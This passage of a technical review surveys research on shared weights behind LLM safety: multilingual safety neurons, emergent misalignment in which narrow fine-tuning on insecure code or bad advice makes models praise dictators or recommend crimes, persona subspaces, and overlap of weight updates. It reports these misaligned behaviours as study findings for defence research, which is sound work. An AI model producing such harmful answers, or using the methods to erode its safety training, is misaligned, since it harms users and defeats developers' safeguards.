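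*Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) takes this further by using language tasks alone to choose where to edit the model. The researchers translated tasks such as naming antonyms and capital cities into twelve languages. They gave a model examples with shuffled answers, replaced one attention head's activation with its average from correct examples, and measured how much this helped the model answer correctly. For each language, they called the heads that helped most its "functional heads". To make the model safer, they subtracted a task vector for harmful behaviour only from the output weights of those heads, which make up about 3% of the model.

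This lowered ASR across languages, and so did a version that used only heads ranked highly in at least 75% of the languages. That version lowered ASR in 84 of 96 combinations of model, language and test and raised it in five, all with Phi-3.5. A common set of heads can therefore improve safety in many languages. But these heads are important for ordinary tasks, not specifically for refusing, and because the method uses about half of all heads, any two languages would share about half of their selected heads by chance.

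### How both claims can be true

Suppose English and Bengali each have 1,000 safety neurons and share 250 of them. Three quarters of each set would be specific to one language, which fits Zhao and colleagues' result. The overlap would still be far larger than chance would produce, and masking the shared neurons could weaken refusals in both languages, which fits Zhang and colleagues' result. The studies differ mainly in which part of the set they emphasise. They also searched different models using different rules, so they may not have found the same shared neurons.

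Refusal may also take two steps. The model first recognises harm in the words of a particular language, then a mechanism shared across languages triggers the refusal. Safety training in English could improve recognition in English without helping much in Bengali, while damage to the shared mechanism would weaken refusals in both. This would explain why safety training often transfers poorly between languages even though harmful fine-tuning in one language affects many others.

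Evidence about layers gives this explanation some support. Zhao and colleagues found that safety broke down almost completely when they switched off safety neurons in only the first third of the layers in Llama 2 and Mistral, or the first half in Llama 3. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found almost no sharing between languages in early layers. If the explanation is right, the overlap between Zhao and colleagues' sets of safety neurons should rise from the early layers to the middle ones.

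### Do more shared neurons make a language safer?

Zhang and colleagues found that languages sharing more safety neurons with English had lower ASRs, and argued that a shortage of shared neurons limits safety in non-English languages. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, found a similar pattern for the total number of safety neurons, shared or not, in a Qwen3 model that accepts images. Across ten languages, this number correlated with ASR at −0.81 when the harm lay mainly in the image and −0.70 when mainly in the text. They also describe the overlap between languages as moderate.

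These correlations could arise because the model interprets some languages poorly, so they do not show that having more neurons makes a language safer. Both studies take a fixed share of neurons for harmful prompts and remove those that also rank highly for ordinary prompts, so the number left measures how differently the model processes the two kinds of prompt. If the model interprets a language poorly, it may process both kinds in much the same way. Few neurons will then remain, and the model will also miss harmful requests, which raises the ASR.

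Some of Zhang and colleagues' figures also conflict with the pattern. In Qwen3 8B, 94.2% of the neurons on the ordinary list for English were also on the harmful list, compared with 90.8% for Bengali. If all the lists were the same size, Bengali would have about 1.6 times as many safety neurons as English, although the model is much less safe in Bengali.

Masking shows that the shared neurons matter within a language, but not that their number explains the differences in safety between languages. Miao and colleagues report that masking shared pathways reduced safety more in languages that had more of them. But they also masked more of the model in those languages, and the attack success rate started lower there, so it had further to rise. A better test would mask the same number of shared neurons in every language. Researchers could also train two copies of a model on refusals, freezing the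 shared neurons in one and an equal number of unshared safety neurons in the other, then compare how much safety each copy gains in a language left out of the training data.

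## Narrow harmful fine-tuning in different domains

Fine-tuning a model on bad answers in one narrow field can make it behave badly in fields the training data didn't cover, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of such answers of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a list of 48 fixed in advance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also produced the effect with bad advice on various subjects, while good advice on the same subjects did not produce it.

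In emergent misalignment, unlike safety erosion, the requests are innocent and only the answers are harmful. One model described below, fine-tuned only on risky financial advice, suggested street racing to a user who said they were bored. Usually, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and counts it as misaligned if alignment is below 30 and coherence is above 50. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, also require both the question and the harmful content to be outside the training domain.

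This makes emergent misalignment a natural test of shared parameters. If a model used separate weights for medicine and finance, training it on bad medical examples would not affect its financial advice. The spread of misalignment between domains shows that some weights serve both, which is expected because most of a model's weights help process every topic. It is harder to establish whether a small, specific set of weights accounts for the spread, and whether that set is the same for every training domain.

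### Removing weights before the harmful training

Orgad and colleagues looked for such a set using three datasets of 6,000 examples each: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples from one domain and had it answer the other 1,000 prompts. They selected the weights that contributed most to those answers, using the method from their harm-type experiments. They then set these weights to zero in the original model and fine-tuned it on 5,000 bad examples from the same domain or a different one. They never removed more than 0.01% of the model's weights.

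The weights were removed before the harmful training, so the training could have built the same behaviour from other weights. Misalignment still fell substantially in all three domains and all three models (Llama 3.1 8B and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5) when the search and the training used the same domain. Removing weights found in one domain also reduced the misalignment caused by another in most cases, but this transfer was less consistent than the transfer between harm types, which was strong for almost every pair.

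The same-domain results are somewhat biased in the method's favor, since Orgad and colleagues chose how many weights to remove to minimize misalignment after training on that domain. The cross-domain results are less biased because the other domains weren't used to make that choice. Removing random weights did not reduce misalignment, even though the random sets matched the selected ones in size and magnitude within every matrix.

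Orgad and colleagues also tested whether models missing the selected weights still learned the narrow behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, since a model that hadn't learned it could not spread it. A judge rated how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 10. The models scored at most 0.54 before fine-tuning and high afterwards, with almost no difference between intact models and those missing the selected weights. This held even on the prompts used to select the weights. Removing the weights therefore limited how far the bad behaviour spread without preventing the models from learning it. It sometimes damaged other abilities, however, and the 14B Qwen model became significantly worse at coding without the extreme-sports set.

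The three sets also shared more weights with one another than with a set found using trivia questions. Trivia is again a weak control, because all three datasets consist of advice and the overlap could come from weights that a model uses for advice of any kind. A set found using good medical advice would have tested this.

### A separate set from the one behind harmful answers

Before fine-tuning each model on the three advice datasets, Orgad and colleagues removed the harm set used in their earlier experiments. This reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by far less than removing weights selected for emergent misalignment.

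The models therefore seem to have two shared sets of weights, one for writing harmful answers on request and another that lets bad behaviour spread from one domain to others. Size is unlikely to explain the difference, because in the 14B Qwen model the harm set came from the top 0.001% of weights by score and the emergent-misalignment sets from the top 0.001 to 0.002%. The occasional reductions suggest that the two sets are not fully independent, and measuring the overlap between their indices would help show how closely they are related. A developer who removed or protected one set could not assume that this had dealt with the other.

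### Shared directions in weight updates

Fine-tuning runs can also share the direction of their whole weight updates, even if no single weight stands out. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Fierro and Roger, 2026) builds on task vectors. According to Orgad and colleagues' summary, it found that updates causing emergent misalignment align with shared misaligned directions in weight space. This agrees with the removal experiment, but similarity between updates alone does not show that the shared direction causes the misalignment. Altaf's experiments showed that updates from unrelated data share some directions, so the natural comparison is an update from training on good advice in the same format.

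In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared individual training examples. They took models already fine-tuned on insecure code and collected their harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They calculated the direction in which training on each harmful answer, and on each of 12,000 code examples, would push the weights in the last four layers. The direction for a randomly chosen insecure example aligned more closely with those for the harmful answers than the direction for a randomly chosen secure example did 86.5% of the time in Mistral Small 24B and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model (chance is 50%). Insecure code and harmful answers therefore push the weights in related directions, at least in models that the code has already misaligned.

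Nadaf looked for the same link in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The first training step on insecure code moved the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more than a step on the same code presented as teaching material, but a step on harmless chat moved it more than either. Most of the effect therefore comes from training on text of any kind, and little of it is specific to bad intent.

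### A persona present before training

Nadaf mainly asked whether harmful training uses something the model already contains. To find a candidate, Nadaf had the original model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was the same, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. For each of four domains, Nadaf kept the four strongest directions of this difference in the 5,120-dimensional activation space.

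The average subspace overlap between domains was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Subspaces for contrasts in writing style, such as formal versus casual, overlapped even more across domains (0.80), so high overlap alone does not indicate a persona. But the core shared by the persona subspaces overlapped by only 0.18 with the core shared by the style subspaces, so the two are largely different.

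Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the share at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Since Nadaf had fixed the subspace before this training, the experiment is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning uses directions already in the model.

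Unlike Orgad and colleagues' removal, this one also eliminated the narrow behaviour, with adherence to the trained bad advice falling from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf points out that this score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so the two are not independent. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to act as a reckless adviser at all, rather than the link between the trained domain and others.

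The persona subspace also does not identify a set of weights. When Nadaf stopped weight updates from writing into this subspace but left activations unchanged, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. A layer can write its changes in other directions that later layers convert into the persona, so blocking updates to the subspace may not block the effect. Nadaf also restricted updates along directions shared by the published misaligned models' weight changes. The judged misalignment rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, although a more sensitive measure based on answer probabilities showed a clearer drop.

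Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, came closer to locating the shared components. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the three advice domains and ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the model's internal state in a misaligned direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models, whereas three random selections of five would share about 0.001 heads on average. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers before and after they replaced the outputs of five heads with those from the original model.

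| Training domain | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Finance | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The test used only nine questions, though with 16 answers to each. Because the heads' outputs also depend on earlier layers, the result shows a common route through the model rather than a common set of changed weights.

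### Where the sharing weakens

Most of these results rest on the same three datasets, all of which consist of advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) also studied insecure code. For each misaligned model, they extracted a direction separating its misaligned answers from its aligned ones. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the medical and financial directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while the medical and insecure-code directions had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%.

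Format accounts for part of the gap. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code with the same content, the resulting direction in a Qwen model had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the original direction. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. On average, the code versions of the data produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated a prompt's domain (medicine, finance or sports) from its task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). For each of the twelve combinations, they trained a model on bad answers and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread more readily to a new domain with the same task than to a new task in the same domain.

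They then built an artificial version of the problem to see why some tasks spread misalignment further. They trained a small model from scratch on sequences made by invented grammars. Every prompt had two valid answers, one labelled "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They first trained the model to give the aligned answers, then trained it on misaligned answers for one task in a single domain. The more accurately the model had performed the task beforehand, the further the misaligned answers spread to other domains. This was partly because well-learned tasks were also easier to misalign in the training domain, but a weaker trend remained after adjusting for that.

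Askin and colleagues suggest that a well-learned task relies on computations shared across domains, so changing them in one domain changes them in the others. They tested only six tasks and did not trace the computations. But their experiment does show that this kind of spread does not require a shared notion of evil, because nothing in the artificial data was harmful.

### Shared disposition or shared machinery?

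Two explanations fit much of this evidence. Bad examples from any domain may strengthen a general disposition in the model, something like a reckless or malicious character. Or the model may use the same weights across domains for a task such as giving advice, so training that changes its medical advice also changes its financial advice.

Nadaf's injection experiment and a control by Betley and colleagues both favour a disposition over general-purpose coding weights as the explanation. In the control, misalignment largely disappeared when they presented the insecure code as material for a security course, even though general-purpose coding weights would have received much the same training. This result is less reliable in smaller models. In Nadaf's runs, the security-course version produced slightly more misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0%) than the plain one (1.8 to 5.2%).

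Other results are harder to explain by a single disposition. Li, Dai and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how close each question was to the training data. After training, models tended to give more misaligned answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment at the best layer for each model. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Domingues and colleagues compared eight types of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different profiles. If every dataset strengthened the same character by the same amount, the profiles should look more alike.

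Training need not act through a disposition, even when the model has it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. LoRA produced misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning on the same data. With bad medical advice, steering the model away from the persona during full fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 19% to 28%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised selected internal features linked to misalignment. This worked for one pass through the training data, but misalignment returned with longer training, even when they froze all the later layers.

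The two explanations predict the same result on the easiest test in a new domain, but different results on harder ones. For example, researchers could remove the weights that Orgad and colleagues' method finds for bad medical advice, then train the model on legal material.

| New training data | If the weights carry a disposition | If the weights carry general advice-giving |
|---|---|---|
| Bad legal advice | Misalignment spreads less | Misalignment spreads less |
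| Contracts drafted to harm the client | Misalignment spreads less | Little change |
| Sound legal advice, always in rhyme | Rhyming still spreads to other topics | Rhyming spreads less |

Orgad and colleagues' cross-domain experiments all belong in the first row, so their results cannot be used to distinguish between the explanations. Given the results on format and task, weights found with medical advice would probably give less protection against the harmful contracts than against the bad legal advice. The rhyming test would be the most informative because its training data contains nothing harmful, so it would measure only whether a habit spreads from one subject to another.

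## Which weights change in different training runs

The methods described so far search for weights that affect behaviour. Researchers can also compare training runs by listing the weights that each run changed. Most of this work is on reinforcement learning, often where a program rather than a learned model scores the answers, for instance by checking the solution to a mathematics problem.

### How many weights change

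*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which here includes DPO. The models' weights were stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and counted as updated if they changed by more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% unchanged. The updated weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers and matrices, except that the normalisation layers hardly changed.

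How many weights change seems to depend more on the training data than on the type of training. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written itself left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged. Safety training could therefore change a small share of the weights or most of them, depending on whether the model or another source wrote the refusals used for training.

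Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two of the runs with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. The new models did as well as the originals or better on every test. In the DPO run, 94.0% of the weights also ended within 0.00001 of their values in the original run, but that figure includes the frozen weights, which match automatically because they changed in neither run. If this run changed about as many weights as the published DPO model (18.6%), roughly a third of the trained weights differed from their original values by more than 0.00001. All the weights agreed to within 0.0001, but that is a loose standard. A weight moves roughly as far in one step as the learning rate, which was 0.0000005, so it would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move 0.0001.

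### Full rank, but a few strong directions

The rank of an update is the number of independent directions it contains. Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates in four models had average ranks above 99% of the maximum, and concluded that reinforcement learning changes few weights but that these changes span almost every direction.

A random matrix gives nearly the same result. Altaf counted the directions at least 1% as strong as the strongest one, and for pure noise this count was 99.6% of the maximum. Rounding errors can also add many weak directions. In the published OLMo 2 1B models, only 13% of the directions in the DPO update and 3% of those in the reinforcement learning update were stronger than rounding alone could produce. Altaf's own DPO run had a few strong directions and many weak ones. The strongest accounted for 5.8% of the update's squared size on average, compared with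 0.6% for noise.

That strongest direction may account for most of training's effect on reasoning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) tests models that keep only the strongest direction of each matrix's update, scaled up to the size of the full update. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), earlier work found that such a model reasons virtually as well as the fully trained one. Updating a matrix along a single direction usually changes almost every weight in it, so the two models could behave alike even though their lists of changed weights differ greatly.

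### Overlap between runs

Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how much the changed weights overlap between runs with different training conditions. They report one-sided overlaps, and the two IoU columns are calculated from their figures.

| What differed between the runs | Weights changed (%) | One-sided overlap (%) | Expected by chance (%) | IoU | Chance IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 36.7 and 36.7 | 60.5 and 60.6 | 36.7 and 36.7 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
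| Training data | 36.7 and 14.6 | 26.7 and 67.1 | 14.6 and 36.7 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9 and 23.0 | 59.1 and 33.2 | 23.0 and 12.9 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

No pair of runs differed only in the algorithm, so the table can't show how much the algorithm matters by itself.

The changed-data row compares DPO on a general mixture of preference data with DPO on mathematics answers. The general run left 63.3% of the weights unchanged and the mathematics run left 85.4% unchanged, so they changed 36.7% and 14.6%. The mathematics run changed 26.7% of the weights that the general run changed, which is 0.267 × 36.7 = 9.8% of the model. The general run changed 67.1% of the weights that the mathematics run changed, which is also 9.8% of the model (0.671 × 14.6). Together the runs changed 36.7 + 14.6 − 9.8 = 41.5% of the model, so the IoU is 9.8 / 41.5 = 0.24. Random sets of these sizes would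 share 0.367 × 14.6 = 5.4% of the model and cover 45.9%, for an IoU of 0.12. The IoU could not exceed 0.40 for sets of these sizes, even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one.

All three overlaps are well above chance, but changing the data seems to make little difference. On a scale from 0% (the overlap expected by chance) to 100% (complete overlap), two runs that differ only in their seed reach 38%, while the runs on different data reach 48%, measured relative to the smaller set. The overlap may therefore come mostly from the model that both runs started from, rather than from what they learned.

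### Weights that are easy to move

Low-precision storage is one explanation. In bfloat16, neighbouring values differ by about 0.4 to 0.8%, and rounding removes any smaller change. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) puts the threshold at roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. At the paper's learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.0005 can cross the threshold in one step, because it needs to move only 0.000002. A weight of 0.02 needs to move 0.00008, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction.

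In their experiments, about 99% of the weights kept the same bfloat16 value at each step, even though about 99% had a non-zero gradient, so nearly all the unchanged weights were still receiving gradients. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their reinforcement learning with 32-bit weights in *RL's Razor*, the model performed identically, but most weights no longer stayed the same.

Another problem is that under the fixed cut-off of 0.00001, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Path Not Taken*. In one model that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, lowering the cut-off to 0.00000001 raised the share of changed weights from 4% to 28%. Zhu and colleagues instead counted every weight whose stored value had changed. By that count, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised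 fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8%. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but the exact shares depend heavily on the counting rule.

Rounding could also create overlap between runs that have learned nothing in common. Suppose that half of a model's weights are easy to move and each has a 66% chance of changing in any run, whatever the data. The other half are hard to move and each has a 7% chance. Each run then changes 36.5% of the weights, and two independent runs have (0.66² + 0.07²) / 2 = 22% of the weights changed in common. The one-sided overlap is therefore 22% / 36.5% = 60%, almost exactly what Mukherjee and colleagues found for two seeds.

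Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from one 1.5-billion-weight model and used mathematics, code or mixed data. In the layer they examined, the average IoU was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. Across the layers, small weights were more likely to change. "Principal" weights, which are the largest entries left after reducing a matrix to its strongest directions, were less likely to change. Zhu and colleagues selected about 70% of the weights using only the original model, and training just those closely reproduced full reinforcement learning.

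They argue that rounding exaggerates the sparsity but does not cause the preference for certain weights. Their training software keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight in which small changes can add up, so a weight that still looks unchanged after many steps did not receive large updates in a consistent direction. They attribute the preference to the structure of the pretrained model. To test this, they rotated and reordered parts of two layers without changing what the model computes. The overlap between the weights that changed in this run and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others.

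The experiment shows that the overlap depends on how the original weights are arranged. It doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, though, because rotation also changes which weights are small, and reordering moves the small weights to new positions. Under either explanation, two safety runs from the same model would probably change many of the same weights even if the model learned unrelated things in each.

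### Runs on different tasks

*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares three models that other groups trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. One writes code, one uses software tools and one answers questions about very long texts. The chance column gives the values expected if each run changed its weights independently of the others.

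| Model | Weights changed (%) | Share of these that neither other run changed (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.2 | 6.3 | 24.6 |
| Tool use | 46.2 | 40.8 | 44.2 |
| Long texts | 54.3 | 47.5 | 52.1 |

Most of the few weights that changed in the coding model also changed in at least one of the other models. The sets of weights that changed in the tool-use and long-text models overlapped only slightly more than random sets would, so sharing a starting model does not guarantee much overlap. These models were trained with different recipes, and the counts use the same 0.00001 cut-off, so the differences may have little to do with the tasks.

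Yuan and colleagues also added only the weight changes unique to one trained model to the original model. This clearly improved performance on the trained model's task and had almost no effect on the other tasks. Weights that change in only one run can therefore hold some of what the model learned in that run, even when other runs share the rest of its changed weights.

Two training runs can also move a shared weight in different directions. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) used LoRA to train two copies of Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps. One copy was trained only on the easiest tasks and the other only on tasks at the next difficulty level. About 65% of the changed weights were the same in both copies, but LoRA largely guarantees this overlap, because it was applied to the same matrices in both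 copies and each update changes nearly every weight in them.

The two runs' task vectors had a cosine of only 0.06 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.0001 for random LoRA updates of the same shape and about 0.8 for two checkpoints from a single run. The similarity grew during training, from 0.002 after the first round to 0.10 after the ninth. The two runs therefore changed many of the same weights, and the directions of their changes were weakly similar, but more so than chance would produce. The changes had the same sign in 51.9% of the shared weights, which is the agreement that a cosine of 0.06 implies for normally distributed changes. The sign agreement is therefore consistent with the same weak similarity, although McClendon describes it as chance.

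The two copies may have learned similar things despite the low cosine. The copy trained on the harder tasks solved 29.8% of the easiest ones, compared with 31.6% for the copy trained on the easiest tasks and 15.8% for the original model. These figures are rough because there were only 57 such tasks. Comparing two checkpoints of one run also overstates how similar separate runs could be, because the later checkpoint builds directly on the earlier one. Altaf found a cosine of only 0.084 between two DPO runs with different seeds and different samples of the same preference data. McClendon used only one seed for each training set, so it is unclear whether two runs on the same tasks would have been any more alike.

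### The experiment that safety research lacks

Very little of this evidence is directly about safety training in two domains. The runs taught mathematics, coding, tool use or general preferences, and none of the studies compared refusals for one type of harm with refusals for another. The comparisons are mainly useful for showing how much overlap to expect from training alone.

Knowing which weights moved may not show what the model forgot, either. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image classifier on a new task and measured how much it forgot of an old one. Three measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for the change in the model's outputs on the new task.

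A direct test would start from one model that follows instructions but has had no safety training. Researchers would train separate copies to refuse requests about either malware or physical harm, using the same number of steps, the same learning rate and 32-bit weights. Each domain would need at least two seeds. Another copy would learn mathematics, and one more would learn to decline a harmless subject, such as cooking, with the same refusal wording.

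Almost every weight moves in 32-bit training, so the comparison should use the 1% of weights that moved most in each run. It should also match weights by original size, so that the overlap does not simply reflect which weights move easily. Runs that differ only in their seed would show the most overlap to expect, and the mathematics copy would show the least. The cooking copy would show how much of the overlap comes from learning to decline. If the malware run overlapped with the physical-harm run no more than with the cooking run, the shared weights would probably serve refusal in general, with no special connection to harm.

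Researchers could then copy the weight changes shared by the malware and physical-harm runs into the starting model and, in a separate test, copy in an equal number of changes that occurred only in the malware runs. They could check whether each set makes the model refuse requests about physical harm.

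## Safety updates compared with mathematics and harmful updates

Two training runs can change the same weights in different directions, so lists of changed weights cannot show whether safety training has directions of its own. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such directions in two Llama and three Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They compared the update from safety training with updates from training on mathematics problems and on harmful answers. Several defences try to keep a model safe by confining its fine-tuning update to supposed safety directions or keeping it away from them, so they depend on whether such directions exist.

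The researchers calculated the safety update in two ways. For the "alignment update", they subtracted the base model's weights from those of the developer's released chat model, so it includes everything the model learned about following instructions. For a narrower version, they fine-tuned the base models on the safe answers in BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels, and again subtracted the base weights.

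### From an update to its main directions

Singular value decomposition, the tool behind subspace overlap, writes an update as a sum of patterns, strongest first:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern responds to one input direction v and adds to one output direction u, with strength σ. The first k output directions are the columns of a matrix U and span the candidate safety subspace. Projecting any other update D onto this subspace gives PD, where P = UUᵀ, and projecting away from it leaves D − PD.

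In a two-dimensional example, suppose the strongest safety direction is u = (0.6, 0.8) and every fine-tuning update is a vector of length 5.

| Case | Update | Part along u | Part left without u | Energy kept along u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | mathematics (4, −3) | (0, 0) | (4, −3) | 0 |
| Separable | harmful (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Mixed | mathematics (5, 0) | (1.8, 2.4) | (3.2, −2.4) | 0.36 |
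| Mixed | harmful (−1.4, 4.8) | (1.8, 2.4) | (−3.2, 2.4) | 0.36 |

In the separable case, training on both kinds of data gives (7, 1), and removing u leaves exactly the mathematics update. In the mixed case, removing u takes the same amount from each update, so it cannot single out the harmful one. The two updates still point in opposite directions along (0.8, −0.6), so updates may still be distinguishable along another direction when u fails to separate them.

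The last column shows the study's first measure, energy kept, which is ‖PD‖² / ‖D‖², the share of the update's squared size that lies in the subspace. The second measure is the subspace overlap described earlier, except that each update contributes as many directions as it needs to reach a chosen share of its own energy. The two numbers of directions, k₁ and k₂, can therefore differ. The overlap expected by chance is the larger of the two divided by the number of dimensions. For example, if one update needs 100 directions and another needs 500 in a space of 1,000 dimensions, the overlap expected by chance is 0.5.

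### Keeping only the safety directions

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the chat models on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each update inside the safety subspace and added it back to the chat model. They tested mathematics with GSM8K and used GPT-4o-mini to rate answers to AdvBench's harmful requests on a scale from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful).

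The harmful updates had no more of their energy in the directions than the mathematics updates did, though they should have had more if the directions were specific to safety. For both kinds of update, the energy kept rose in proportion to the number of directions, and random directions kept just as much. Rounding may partly explain why the energy was spread so evenly, because the researchers loaded the models in bfloat16.

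The directions did differ in their effect on behaviour. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions.

| Model | Accuracy (%), no update → full update | Safety directions | Random directions | Harmfulness, no update → full update | Safety directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 → 36 | 21 | 17 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 → 30 | 24 | 23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
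| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47 → 61 | 53 | 50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 → 72 | 64 | 63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 → 81 | 74 | 75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |

The safety directions accounted for more of the mathematics gain than random directions did in most cases, and for more of the harm in every case. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect, and that they amplify useful and harmful learning equally. Li and colleagues, who compared the ten safety datasets, argue that a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, and that the same understanding makes it useful. This is a reason to expect some overlap between safety and usefulness.

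The safety directions seem somewhat more relevant to harm than to mathematics, though far from specific to it, so "equally" is slightly too strong. Averaged over the five models, they accounted for 37% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 13% for random directions. For the mathematics gain, the figures were 29% and 20%. The advantage over random directions is therefore 24 percentage points for harm and 9 for mathematics, or 24 and 12 with half of the directions. These averages are rough because the accuracies are rounded and Qwen2.5 7B gained only seven points in total.

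### Removing them from a mixed update

Developers are more likely to encounter updates that mix useful and harmful learning. The researchers simulated this by fine-tuning the models on data that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. They then removed the safety directions from the update, which lowered both accuracy and harmfulness. Removing the safety directions reduced accuracy more than removing random directions did, and lowered harmfulness at about the same rate.

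In Llama 2 7B, the mixed training raised accuracy from 20% to 30% and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. With half of the directions removed, accuracy was 25% and harmfulness 2.15, whether the researchers chose the directions from the alignment update or at random. The paper is inconsistent about whether its table counts the directions kept or removed, but the number is the same at one half. Removing a random half therefore eliminated 69% of the added harmfulness but only half of the accuracy gain. A projection's success is evidence about safety directions only if the projection does better than removing directions at random.

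Neither general damage nor excessive caution explains the results. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU accuracy stayed within about a point across all projections, and the models refused only 3 to 6% of harmless questions. The researchers also projected ten layers of the smallest Qwen model one at a time, and no layer separated safety from mathematics.

### Comparing the updates pair by pair

The third experiment measured the overlap between the main directions of each pair of updates, without assuming that the alignment update contains the right directions. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap the most, since one strengthens safety and the other weakens it. Their opposite effects would not reduce the overlap, because a direction and its reverse span the same line.

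Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but in the chat models the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. The alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. In the models with narrower safety training, the mathematics and safety updates overlapped most, and much more than the harmful and safety updates did, even though the safe and harmful answers came from the same collection. A version of Llama 3.2 1B that learned safety through DPO gave the same results.

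The training process may partly explain the first of these orderings. The mathematics and harmful runs started from the same chat model and used the same settings, while the alignment update came from a developer's much longer training. Altaf's DPO runs overlapped almost as much with scrambled preferences as with real ones, so a shared process can produce considerable overlap by itself. The training process explains the second ordering less well, because the mathematics and harmful runs shared a process but were not the closest pair in that ordering. The amount of training could also matter, since with batches of 32 the mathematics run took about 625 steps and the harmful run 125. The comparison also lacks a second harmful run on different data, which would show how much overlap to expect between updates known to have the same purpose.

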